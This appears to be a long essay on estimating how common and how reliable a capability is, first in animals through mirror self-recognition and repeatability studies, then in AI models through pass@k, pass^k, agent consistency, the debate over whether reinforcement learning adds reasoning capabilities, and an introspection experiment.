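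Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary think most failures are false negatives. They call it "highly irrational" to suppose that only the members of a species that pass have a mental image of themselves. They suggest that more curious or sensitive individuals are more likely to touch a meaningless spot, and that the rest have no reason to bother. The test surely produces false negatives in people, including the Kenyan children in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*.

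If they are right, pass rates should rise sharply once experimenters find a mark that the animals care about, as happened when cleaner wrasse got brown marks instead of blue ones, and species that have always failed should begin to pass. Almost nobody has tried this. Apart from the wrasse work, the closest attempt is an experiment in which researchers put a dot of chocolate cream on marmosets, small monkeys that love it. The marmosets tried to eat the chocolate off the mirror and didn't touch the dots on themselves, even though they had plenty of experience with mirrors and could use one to get hidden food.

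Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary accept that the marmosets probably didn't recognise their own faces. This also counts against another of their proposals, that an animal which uses a mirror as a tool has already recognised itself in it. (They note that the experimenters hadn't first taught the marmosets to eat chocolate off visible parts of their bodies, so the test could have been better.)

Like Macphail's null hypothesis, the idea of false negatives can be used to explain away any failure. If an animal ignores a mark, the mark may have been unsuitable, or the animal may avoid eye contact or rely on smell. Some of these explanations are surely correct. Dogs, for example, take little interest in mirrors but spend longer sniffing their own urine when someone has added a new smell to it. But researchers should test such explanations, for example by marking an ape's wrist to check whether the ape is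 interested in marks at all.

### The strict view

Gallup and Anderson argued in 2020 that only chimpanzees and, to some extent, orangutans have given conclusive evidence of self-recognition. According to Kohda and colleagues, Gallup and Anderson's criteria are that several studies should find positive results, ideally in different laboratories, that a reasonable number of individuals should pass, and that further experiments should exclude other explanations. These criteria are sensible and would have kept people from concluding too much from the results for two magpies, one elephant or Natasha.

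On this view, successes in other species should mostly fail to replicate or turn out to have simpler explanations. The magpie result is a good example of a failure to replicate. For a simpler explanation, Gallup and Anderson point to two macaques that had stopped threatening their reflections and seemed to have got used to them. When someone moved the mirror to another side of the cage, the macaques started threatening them again. They had learned to ignore the reflection in one place, but hadn't learned that the monkey in the mirror was harmless, let alone that it was them.

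Kohda and colleagues gave six cleaner wrasse the same test in 2022, and none became aggressive when the mirror moved. The fish also do well on the second criterion, with a pass rate more than twice that of chimpanzees. They do less well on the first criterion because all the studies come from one group in Osaka and its collaborators, even if different students ran them. A successful replication by an unconnected laboratory would make the strict view difficult to defend in its present form, and a failed one would strengthen it considerably.

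The strict view requires only "a reasonable number" of chimpanzees to pass, but its supporters still have to explain why most fail. They can say that some are too young, grew up in isolation or got bored, since chimpanzees that pass once often lose interest in later tests. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary explain failures in other species in similar ways. The two sides disagree mostly about when to accept such explanations. Gallup and Anderson accept them once enough members of a species have passed, while Kohda and colleagues think they may also apply to a species in which no animal has passed.

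### Why a pass rate of 40% isn't a degree of self-recognition

Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, who drew attention to partial pass rates, don't read them as support for de Waal's gradualism, although 40% can look like a point on a scale. They reject the theory that self-awareness appeared once, in the ancestor of the great apes, but they also think gradualism is an unlikely explanation of the results. They ask why natural selection would have given a small fish a higher level of self-awareness than most mammals and birds. They propose instead that the common ancestor of bony fish and land vertebrates already had the basis for a mental image of itself, and that most of its descendants have it too.

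This is a firmer position than some of them took in 2022, when Kohda and colleagues agreed with de Waal that self-awareness needn't be all or nothing. Even then, they thought its degree might vary between species in ways unrelated to the mirror test. Sogawa and colleagues likewise reject both the single origin and the gradual scale, and call mirror self-recognition a skill that self-awareness makes possible. If they are right, a species in which every animal is self-aware could have a pass rate of 97%, 40% or zero, depending on the mark used.

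People also read too much into the mark test. *Through the looking glass*, a study of marked dolphins, points out that carrion crows fail the test but show the same behavioural and electrical signs that researchers use to identify conscious perception in humans. A crow's failure is therefore a bad reason to think it isn't conscious.

Retesting the same chimpanzees would help to separate these explanations, as would giving them a mark they have some reason to remove. If most of the chimpanzees that had failed then passed, as the six fish did, their earlier failures were false negatives. If the same ones kept failing even though they wiped identical marks off their arms, that would start to suggest that chimpanzees differ in whether they can recognise themselves. Evidence that self-recognition comes in degrees would have to show some individuals passing only when the mark is large or when they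 can feel it, and others passing without such help.

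## Estimating how common a capability is within a species

The pass rate on a test would equal prevalence, the share of animals that have the capability, if every animal with the capability passed and every animal without it failed. In real tests, some animals with the capability fail and some without it pass. *Sensitivity* is the chance that an animal with the capability passes, and the *false-positive rate* is the chance that an animal without it passes. Researchers who have estimates of both can calculate prevalence from the pass rate.

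### From a pass rate to prevalence

Suppose that 60 of 100 monkeys have a capability, and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. On average, 48 of the 60 monkeys with the capability will pass, and so will 4 of the 40 without it. That makes 52 passes. In general:

pass rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives:

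prevalence = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the monkeys, this is 42% divided by 70%, which is 60%, as it should be.

A pass rate of 35% is about the middle of the range for great apes, elephants and magpies in the mirror test. With that pass rate and an assumed false-positive rate of 5%, the estimate of how common the capability is depends heavily on the test's sensitivity.

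| Sensitivity | Prevalence that gives a 35% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 65% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 35% | 100% |

So the same result could mean that about a third of the animals recognise themselves or that all of them do. A sensitivity between 5% and 35% would imply a prevalence above 100%, so anyone who estimated it in that range would have to revise either that estimate or the false-positive rate. With perfect sensitivity, raising the false-positive rate to 20% would lower the estimated prevalence from 32% to 19%.

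A test's sensitivity also varies with the group tested and the details of the procedure. If all 82 rural Kenyan children in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* could recognise themselves, the mark test had a sensitivity of about 2% in that group. If all cleaner wrasse recognise themselves, its sensitivity for them is nearly 100% with a brown mark and close to zero with a blue one.

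*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) avoids guessing the sensitivity. It estimates the share of individuals that would pass a particular test because they have the effect being tested for, rather than by luck. The calculation is the one above with the sensitivity set to 100%. Any lower sensitivity would make the estimated prevalence higher, so the result is a minimum. A 35% pass rate therefore means that at least about 32% of the animals have the capability, before allowing for sample size.

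Researchers still need the false-positive rate. They can measure part of it with a control, such as counting how often animals touch the marked spot when there is no mirror. Ahmad and colleagues complain that most mirror studies have left out a control condition. Even a good control only measures accidental touches. It would not identify an animal that passes without the capability being tested, as Clever Hans did with arithmetic.

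### Telling the explanations apart

Testing the same animals a second time, which distinguished the erratic species from the divided one, also helps estimate how common a capability is. Suppose either 32% of animals have the capability and always pass, or all of them have it and each passes 35% of the time. If researchers test 100 animals twice, they should see roughly the following:

| Result over two tests | 32% have it and always pass | All have it and pass 35% of the time |
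|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 32 | 12 |
| Pass one | 6 | 46 |
| Fail both | 62 | 42 |

Retesting the animals that failed the first test helps show whether they lack the capability or just underperformed that day. Only 5% of them should pass the second test if they lack it, compared with 35% if they have it.

Retesting alone can't settle the question, because an animal that has the capability may still fail every time for another reason. Perhaps all 100 chimpanzees recognise themselves but only about a third care about the dye. That same third would then pass every time, and the results would look like those in the middle column.

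A second task helps if animals fail it for different reasons. Suppose that 40% of chimpanzees touch a spot of dye, 50% use a mirror to remove something sticky from their backs, and 25% do both. Suppose also that no chimpanzee can do either without recognising itself. The half that passed the sticky test must have the capability, and only half of those touched the dye, so the dye test has a sensitivity of 50%. The 40% of chimpanzees that passed the dye test are therefore half of those that recognise themselves, which puts the total at 80%.

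This calculation assumes that failing one test doesn't make an animal more likely to fail the other. If bored chimpanzees fail both, the groups that pass each test will overlap more, and the estimated prevalence will be too low. For example, if 35% had passed both tests, the same calculation would give 57%.

Researchers can also change one detail of a test to see how much its sensitivity varies. A method from Ince and colleagues compares two tests on the same sample. In their simulated example, 27 of 50 participants pass one test and 13 pass another, with 8 passing both. The first test would detect an effect in a larger share of the population than the second, by an estimated 28 percentage points (96% interval, 8 to 46). Researchers could use this method to estimate how much results differ between brown and blue marks on the same cleaner wrasse.

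### What a few animals can show

These calculations treat the pass rate as known, but testing a handful of animals gives only a rough estimate of it. For example, one of three Asian elephants passed the mirror test. If we generously assume that the test makes no errors, the pass rate in the whole species equals the prevalence.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a *prior*, which states how likely each possible answer is before anyone sees the results. A uniform prior treats every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The results then shift the odds. If 10% of elephants have the capability, exactly one of three will pass about 24% of the time. If a third have it, this happens 44% of the time, and if 80% have it, about 10% of the time. A prevalence of a third therefore becomes the best guess, but none of these figures is out of the question. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 81%.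 (The classical method that gives 1% to 91% for the same elephants uses no prior and tends to err towards wide intervals.)

Testing more animals narrows the interval. Ten passes in 30 would give about 19% to 51%, and 100 in 300 would give about 28% to 39%. But if the test's sensitivity is unknown, researchers who tested 300 elephants would know the pass rate quite well and might still not know whether a third of elephants recognise themselves or all of them do.

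Samples in comparative cognition are usually much smaller than that. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* lists 15 studies that used a mark test, each with one to six gorillas. In one, two of four gorillas recognised themselves. In another, none of four touched the marks on their faces, though they were interested in marks on their wrists. Both results could come from the same underlying pass rate. If a quarter of gorillas would pass, none of four would do so about 32% of the time, and two of four about 21% of the time.

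### Counting individuals instead of averaging them

Psychologists usually ask whether the average score of a group differs from what they would expect if there were no effect. Ince and colleagues propose testing each individual separately, with enough trials to tell its performance from chance, and then using the number that succeed to estimate prevalence. Their method, Bayesian prevalence, gives a best estimate and an interval. For instance, if 24 of 30 people show an effect on a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the estimate is 79%, with a 96% interval from 61% to 91%. (They use 96% to remind readers that the usual 95% is arbitrary.)

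The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In one simulation, Ince and colleagues compared two groups of 20 people. Nearly everyone in the first group had a moderate effect. In the second, three quarters had almost none and the rest had a very large one. The averages were about the same, and the usual test found no difference, but Bayesian prevalence estimated that the effect was 61 percentage points more common in the first group.

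When prevalence is estimated by counting the individuals that pass a test, the result depends heavily on how many trials each one gets. Suppose that every crow in a species picks the right one of two cups 70% of the time, and that a crow passes if its score is one that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time. With 20 trials, a crow needs 15 correct choices, and about 42% of the crows will pass. With 100 trials, it needs 59, and about 99% will pass. The same capability would therefore look occasional in the species after a short test and nearly universal after a long one. Ince and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where more trials per participant raised the estimated prevalence, while more participants mainly made the estimate more precise.

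Under one rule, an effect is *typical* of a population if its prevalence is above 50%. Researchers can test this by asking how surprising their results would be if the prevalence were exactly 50%. With a 5% false-positive rate and the conventional 5% significance threshold, a study of seven animals could support the claim only if all seven passed. With 20 animals, at least 15 would have to pass.

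A much smaller number is enough to show that *some* animals have the capability. If none did, three or more of five would pass by luck only about once in 860 experiments. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) shows how many must pass, for a given number tested, to support a given minimum prevalence. Four passes in five, 10 in 20 and 22 in 50 all support a prevalence of at least about 25%.

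Researchers can't use the method on a single subject such as Kanzi. Ince and colleagues add that it is hard to use when a task depends on novelty, because researchers can't collect many trials from each individual. This seriously limits its use with the mirror test, since chimpanzees that pass once often lose interest.

### Whether the same animals keep passing

Prevalence is of little use if individuals do well one week and badly the next, because passing a test would not show that an animal had a lasting ability. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, checked whether performance was stable in 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo: 24 chimpanzees, eight bonobos, six gorillas and five orangutans. An experimenter tested them every two weeks in two phases of 14 rounds each, spread over about a year and a half.

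| Task | What the ape had to do | Average performance over time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze following | Look up when the experimenter looked at the ceiling | Fell early on, then stayed low |
| Direct causal inference | Choose the cup that rattled when shaken | Above chance throughout |
| Inference by exclusion | Choose the other cup when the shaken one was silent | At chance for most of the first phase, then rose |
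| Quantity discrimination | Choose seven pieces of food over five | Above chance throughout |
| Delay of gratification (second phase only) | Wait 20 seconds for a larger reward | Varied within a steady range |

The apes that did well in one round mostly did well in the others. Bohn and colleagues used a statistical model to separate lasting differences between apes from temporary ones, such as being distracted that day, and from measurement error. Lasting differences accounted for more than 75% of the variation not due to measurement error on every task.

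Some tasks measured these differences more precisely than others. On most tasks, about three quarters of the variation in scores reflected true differences between apes, but on quantity discrimination only about half did. (Psychologists call this share the "reliability" of a test, which is not the same as how reliably an ape succeeds.) As a group, the apes clearly chose the larger amount in every round, but a single round was a poor guide to which apes were best at it. The experimenters replaced a task on switching between rules because it produced no meaningful results.

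Most of the improvement on inference by exclusion probably came from a few apes, mainly in one of the two chimpanzee groups. They got better fairly suddenly in the second phase and stayed better, so a study that stopped after a few rounds would have missed their improvement. Because prevalence can change within the same group of animals, a prevalence figure should be reported with its date and how much practice the animals had had.

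Stable scores are good evidence that apes don't fail mostly because of passing moods. They are weaker evidence that the apes differ in reasoning because, as Bohn and colleagues acknowledge, an ape may be inattentive or uninterested every time it is tested. The same problem arises with the chimpanzees that never care about dye.

A study of rhesus monkeys found less consistent results. Diaz, Hernández-Pacheco and Rosati (2024), in *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi-free-ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, studied 204 adults on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico where more than 1,500 monkeys live in groups they form themselves. The researchers used two tasks and tried to repeat both a year later. In one, they timed how long each monkey looked at photographs of other monkeys with neutral or threatening faces. In the other, a person looked straight up, and the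 researchers recorded whether the monkey did too.

*Repeatability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between individuals. It is 0 if knowing which monkey was tested doesn't help predict the score, and 1 if it predicts the score exactly. Repeatability was between 0.18 and 0.36 for the photographs, and was higher for threatening faces. It was 0.16 for following gaze on the first trial. Across all the trials, a monkey's gaze following in the first year didn't predict its gaze following in the second.

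On the first gaze trial, 38.6% of the monkeys looked up, but this doesn't mean that 38.6% of rhesus monkeys can follow a gaze. By the fourth trial, only 22.2% looked up. Monkeys don't lose a capability in a few minutes, so they had probably learned that there was nothing to see. The number of tests also matters. If every monkey had the same 38.6% chance of looking up each year, 62% would do so in at least one of two years, and this share would keep growing with more years of testing.

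The difference between the two studies may be partly due to how they measured gaze following. Bohn and colleagues gave each ape eight trials per round, while Diaz and colleagues compared single trials a year apart. One yes-or-no response is a very noisy measure of an individual. However, the monkeys' repeatability is in line with *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018), which combined results from 25 species and found averages between 0.15 and 0.28.

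Some individual results are even less certain. In *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts*, nine grackles learned which of two options held food and then had to switch whenever the experimenter moved the food to the other one. Their repeatability was 0.13, with an interval from about 0 to 0.43. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, the birds were consistent over the whole study but not between the breeding season and the rest of the year. Researchers often don't test whether individuals are consistent. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, found that only six of the papers it covered, or 13%, had done so.

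### Which animals get tested

All of these estimates assume that the animals in the study resemble those outside it. They may not, for example because some animals drop out. Suppose 30 monkeys start a test, 20 finish it and 10 of those pass. The pass rate among the finishers is 50%, but for all 30 monkeys it could have been anywhere from 33%, if none of the drop-outs would have passed, to 67%, if all of them would have.

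Schubiger, Kissling and Burkart (2019), in *Does opportunistic testing bias cognitive performance in primates?*, looked for this bias in 27 marmosets and eight squirrel monkeys. They gave each monkey as long as it needed to complete tests of memory, self-control, learning and quantity, then compared those that finished on schedule with those that were slower. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that excluding slow monkeys does little to bias results, at least in these species. A few monkeys took part too little to be scored, so the study doesn't show how they would have performed.

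Animals in captivity also differ in how they grew up and how much experience they have with experiments. In Leipzig, apes that had spent longer in research did better. A review by Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, reports that orangutans that were more interested in humans were better at solving problems. But it also reports that chimpanzees raised by their mothers and those raised in nurseries did equally well on 13 of 16 tasks in a widely used set.

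Estimates can depend just as much on which groups researchers visit. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) studied wild Australian magpies (a different species from the ones in the mirror test) living in 14 groups of three to 12 birds. Birds from larger groups did better on four tests of learning, memory and self-control. Body size, food intake and time spent on the task didn't explain the difference. The link with group size appeared only as young birds grew up, so living with more birds may have improved their performance. Testing only small groups would underestimate what the species can do.

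Chimpanzees' social tolerance varies more between communities than it was thought to vary between species, so claims about it also depend on which group is studied. Researchers who followed four communities over time found that how readily the animals fed close together, one sign of tolerance, depended on who was in the group. A researcher who studied only the least tolerant community would have seen what looked like a difference between species.

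Statisticians can estimate how much information a study loses by testing animals from only a few groups. Suppose that 30% of the variation in a score lies between groups and that researchers test 10 chimpanzees in each of four groups. Testing those 40 chimpanzees would estimate the species average only about as precisely as testing 11 chimpanzees from 11 different groups. If all 40 came from one group, researchers could not tell how unusual that group was.

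Group membership was the best predictor of performance in Leipzig, where even two groups of chimpanzees in the same zoo differed from each other. The orangutans did best on the tasks that didn't involve following someone's gaze, but there were only five of them. Bohn and colleagues decline to treat this as a difference between species, which seems right. They report that the median sample in their field is seven animals, and recommend that laboratories pool their animals in projects such as ManyPrimates.

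Large comparisons of this kind can also measure traits that interfere with testing. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (2025) examined how birds of many species respond to unfamiliar objects. Individual birds were fairly consistent, with a repeatability of 0.43 without a new object and 0.52 with one. These figures are higher than the averages for cognitive performance, although the species and methods differ. A bird that is always nervous around new things could fail every test that uses a new apparatus, and its repeated failures would look like a lack of the capability. Researchers could help to show how many failures are due to fear by recording how long each bird takes to approach the apparatus and letting nervous birds get used to it before retesting them.

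## Occasional and reliable success in AI models

It makes more sense to treat a language model as one individual that researchers can test thousands of times than to treat each copy of it as an individual. One attempt at one task is then a trial, and reliability and breadth mean much the same for a model as for a chimpanzee. Prevalence, which researchers estimate in apes by counting how many have a capability, is of little use for a model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and a developer can run any number of identical copies at once, which either all have a capability or all lack it.

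Models in the same family can differ far more than most animals of one species do. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested several sizes of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. On 164 programming problems, a small version solved 13.2% at the first attempt and one forty times larger solved 28.8%. Developers also choose which models to build and release, so a figure such as "40% of models can do this" depends mostly on which models someone chose to list.

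A model with the same weights can also behave differently when its prompt or tools change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. They reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, and many of the models were sensitive to the wording. They also warn that the same models might look more or less reliable with a different scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of tools.

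An animal's performance also depends on the test conditions, as it did for the pigeons in the matching experiments. But an animal remembers earlier trials, and this can affect how it responds in later ones. Kanzi may have been bored by repeated questions about juice, and the monkeys on Cayo Santiago soon stopped looking up. A model normally starts each attempt with no memory of the others, so its trials are much closer to independent.

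Experimenters can adjust how much a model's answers vary, which they can't do with a crow's behavior. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had a hundred, since varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most likely word and so give the same answer every time, but Rabanser and colleagues found that results still varied from run to run. Rounding errors and the load on the servers can change an answer.

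Independent attempts can all fail because of the same flaw in the test. Voudouris and colleagues give "100,100,100 + 999,999" as an example of a sum that is hard because of how models split text into tokens. A thousand failures on that prompt would not show that a model can't add, just as the cleaner wrasse ignoring blue marks does not show that it can't recognize itself in a mirror.

### Three reports on the same attempts

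Suppose a model attempts every task in a benchmark several times. The simplest measure of its performance is *average success*, the share of all attempts that succeed. Another is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A third is *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, also averaged over the tasks. The three measures are equal when *k* is 1.

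For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Chen and colleagues show one problem that Codex got right 90% of the time and another that it got right 0.5% of the time. At those rates, Codex would have a 35% chance of solving the first problem ten times in a row and a 39% chance of solving the second at least once in a hundred attempts.

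Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives answers that are wrong on average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and researchers run it twice to estimate that figure. A quarter of the time it fails twice, and the formula gives 0%. Half the time it succeeds once, which gives 75%, and a quarter of the time it succeeds twice, which gives 100%. These estimates average 62.5%, which is too low. The same method overestimates pass^2, giving 37.5% on average instead of 25%.

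The remedy is to run the model *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and ask what would happen if someone drew *k* of those runs at random. If *c* of the *n* runs succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

With two runs and *k* = 2, the pass@k estimate is 100% if either run succeeded and 0% otherwise. If each run has a 50% chance of success, the estimate averages 75%, which is the true value. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021, using 200 runs per problem, and credited the pass@k metric itself to Kulal and colleagues (2019). Yao, Shinn and colleagues added pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), because a company that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to get them right every time.

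Both estimators assume that the runs are independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents, criticises evaluations that count the test cases for a single program as if they were separate attempts. Passing one of ten tests is not the same as solving the problem in one of ten attempts.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt and 77.5% within a hundred, but the second figure requires running each program against the tests to find the one that works. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it worked for only 44.5% of the problems. A high pass@100 is very useful to a programmer with good tests and much less useful to someone who can't tell which of a hundred answers is right. (It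 also matters to anyone worried about rare dangerous successes.)

### Two models that average 50%

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, an earlier paper with the same main title, compare an imaginary model that succeeds half the time on every task with one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. The first model is like the erratic species, and the second is like the narrow species.

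| Report | Half the time on every task | Always on half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in 2 attempts | 75% | 50% |
| Both of 2 attempts succeed | 25% | 50% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 99.9% | 50% |
| All 10 attempts succeed | 0.1% | 50% |

Pass@10 would make the first model look nearly perfect, and pass^10 would make it look useless.

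Real models fall between the two. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests, such as returning a water bottle, and succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if its chance of success had been 61% on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on 61% of the tasks and always failed the rest. So it must have nearly always succeeded on some tasks and had varying results on others.

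Some of this variation came from the customer, played by another language model that worded its requests differently each time, so some failures may have been due to confusing requests. Mistakes in a benchmark can instead make an agent look like a narrow model, because it can do a task properly and still be marked as failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

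Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They run each task five times, take the success rate, double it, subtract one and square the result. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does one on which it always fails. A task on which it succeeds half the time scores close to 0. (With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance would average 0.2, since it can't succeed exactly two and a half times.)

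The models tested were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and all of them, including the newest, had low consistency. Over that period, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which also includes how well agents handle rewordings and technical faults and how well they predict their own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. A model that always fails a task also counts as consistent, so a small model could score well partly by never solving the hard tasks.

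Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of tasks on which a model's success rate reaches some threshold, and varying that threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the first imaginary model reaches it on every task and the second on half. At 80%, the first reaches it on none and the second still on half. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. At *k* = 1, every threshold counts equally, which gives the average success rate. At *k* = 10, about 89% of the weight falls on thresholds below 20%, so pass@10 mostly measures how many tasks a model can do at least occasionally.

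The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of one model with different methods and tested them on integration problems. Training with GRPO reached a 20% success rate on 66% of the problems, compared with 60% for PPO. When the threshold was 80%, PPO was ahead by 56% to 49%.

### Whether training adds capabilities or makes rare ones reliable

A developer usually trains a *base model* to predict text and then trains it further. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models usually become much better at mathematics and programming this way. Researchers disagree about whether the models gain new capabilities or just use old ones more reliably.

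Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and that it can make some problems unsolvable in practice.

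They also found that, on a hard mathematics contest, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although they checked this on only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did raise its pass@k at every *k*, so their method can detect an expansion.

One objection is that a base model may be guessing. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A model guessing evenly among them would have about a 99.98% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. On a harder version of this set, the base model beat the trained ones when given enough attempts, but its advantage depended on problems it solved in less than about 1% of attempts.

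Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found the crossover in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. So guessing explains some of the crossover on tasks with few possible answers, but probably not most of it elsewhere.

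The disagreement is also partly about how often a model has to succeed before it has a capability. A model with a 0.27% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within 256 attempts about half the time. The same results can be described in two ways. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success, the model lacks the capability and training gives it the capability. If a single sound solution is enough, as in an existence proof, the base model already had it.

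#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Average pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Much of the decline came from training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

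Part of a gain like this can be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and could then solve it in the next batch without any training in between. The other experiment is more convincing. After training only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, the model had a higher pass@256 than the base model on difficult benchmarks.

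In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied a small model whose entire earlier training they controlled. It learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a limit on how much it could write. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

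Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step. The model had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step, and it reused them on other problems. The researchers found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

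This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures that a model almost never used before training. But the shortcuts were built from rules the model already knew, so someone on Yue's side could say the ingredients were there from the start. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that combining such ingredients does create a new capability. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. An improvement in degree on each step would look like a new capability to anyone who tested only whole problems.

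In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular sentence. One model that at first produced it in about 3.5% of attempts eventually learned to do so reliably, while a smaller one that produced it in about 0.5% never did. A model that almost never succeeds rarely gets a reward to learn from. When the researchers gave partial credit for getting closer, training could teach behaviour that the model had hardly ever shown. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come largely from all-or-nothing rewards.

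Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, defend the original view. They followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the internal signals that distinguish correct from mistaken steps barely changed. They infer that training made the model more likely to use its best reasoning without changing that reasoning. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it fall. But the rise amounts to only about three of the 128 problems, and the model had so little room to improve that the experiment can't show much about whether training adds capabilities.

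Pass@k may not be the right measure for settling the matter. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that it depends only on how often a model is right. If training replaced five correct methods with one but left the success rate the same, pass@k wouldn't change at any *k*. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also treats pass@k as only one measure of what a base model can already do.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds, and may add new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. That seems about right for the experiments so far, but most of them used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

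### A capability that shows in one trial out of five

Anthropic's experiments on introspection are an example of a capability that a model shows only sometimes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can notice something about its own internal state. He found the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with a concept, such as "bread", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

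Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Guessing would be right half the time on a test with two cups, but here it would almost never produce the right concept. The 20% rate is therefore decent evidence that the model sometimes detects the injection, even though it usually doesn't.

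The 20% success rate applies only under the best conditions. Lindsey had to inject the pattern at the right depth in the model and at the right strength, because the model didn't detect weak injections and gave incoherent answers after strong ones. The rate is also an average over many concepts, so it doesn't show whether the model has a 20% chance of detecting each concept or always detects the same fifth of them.

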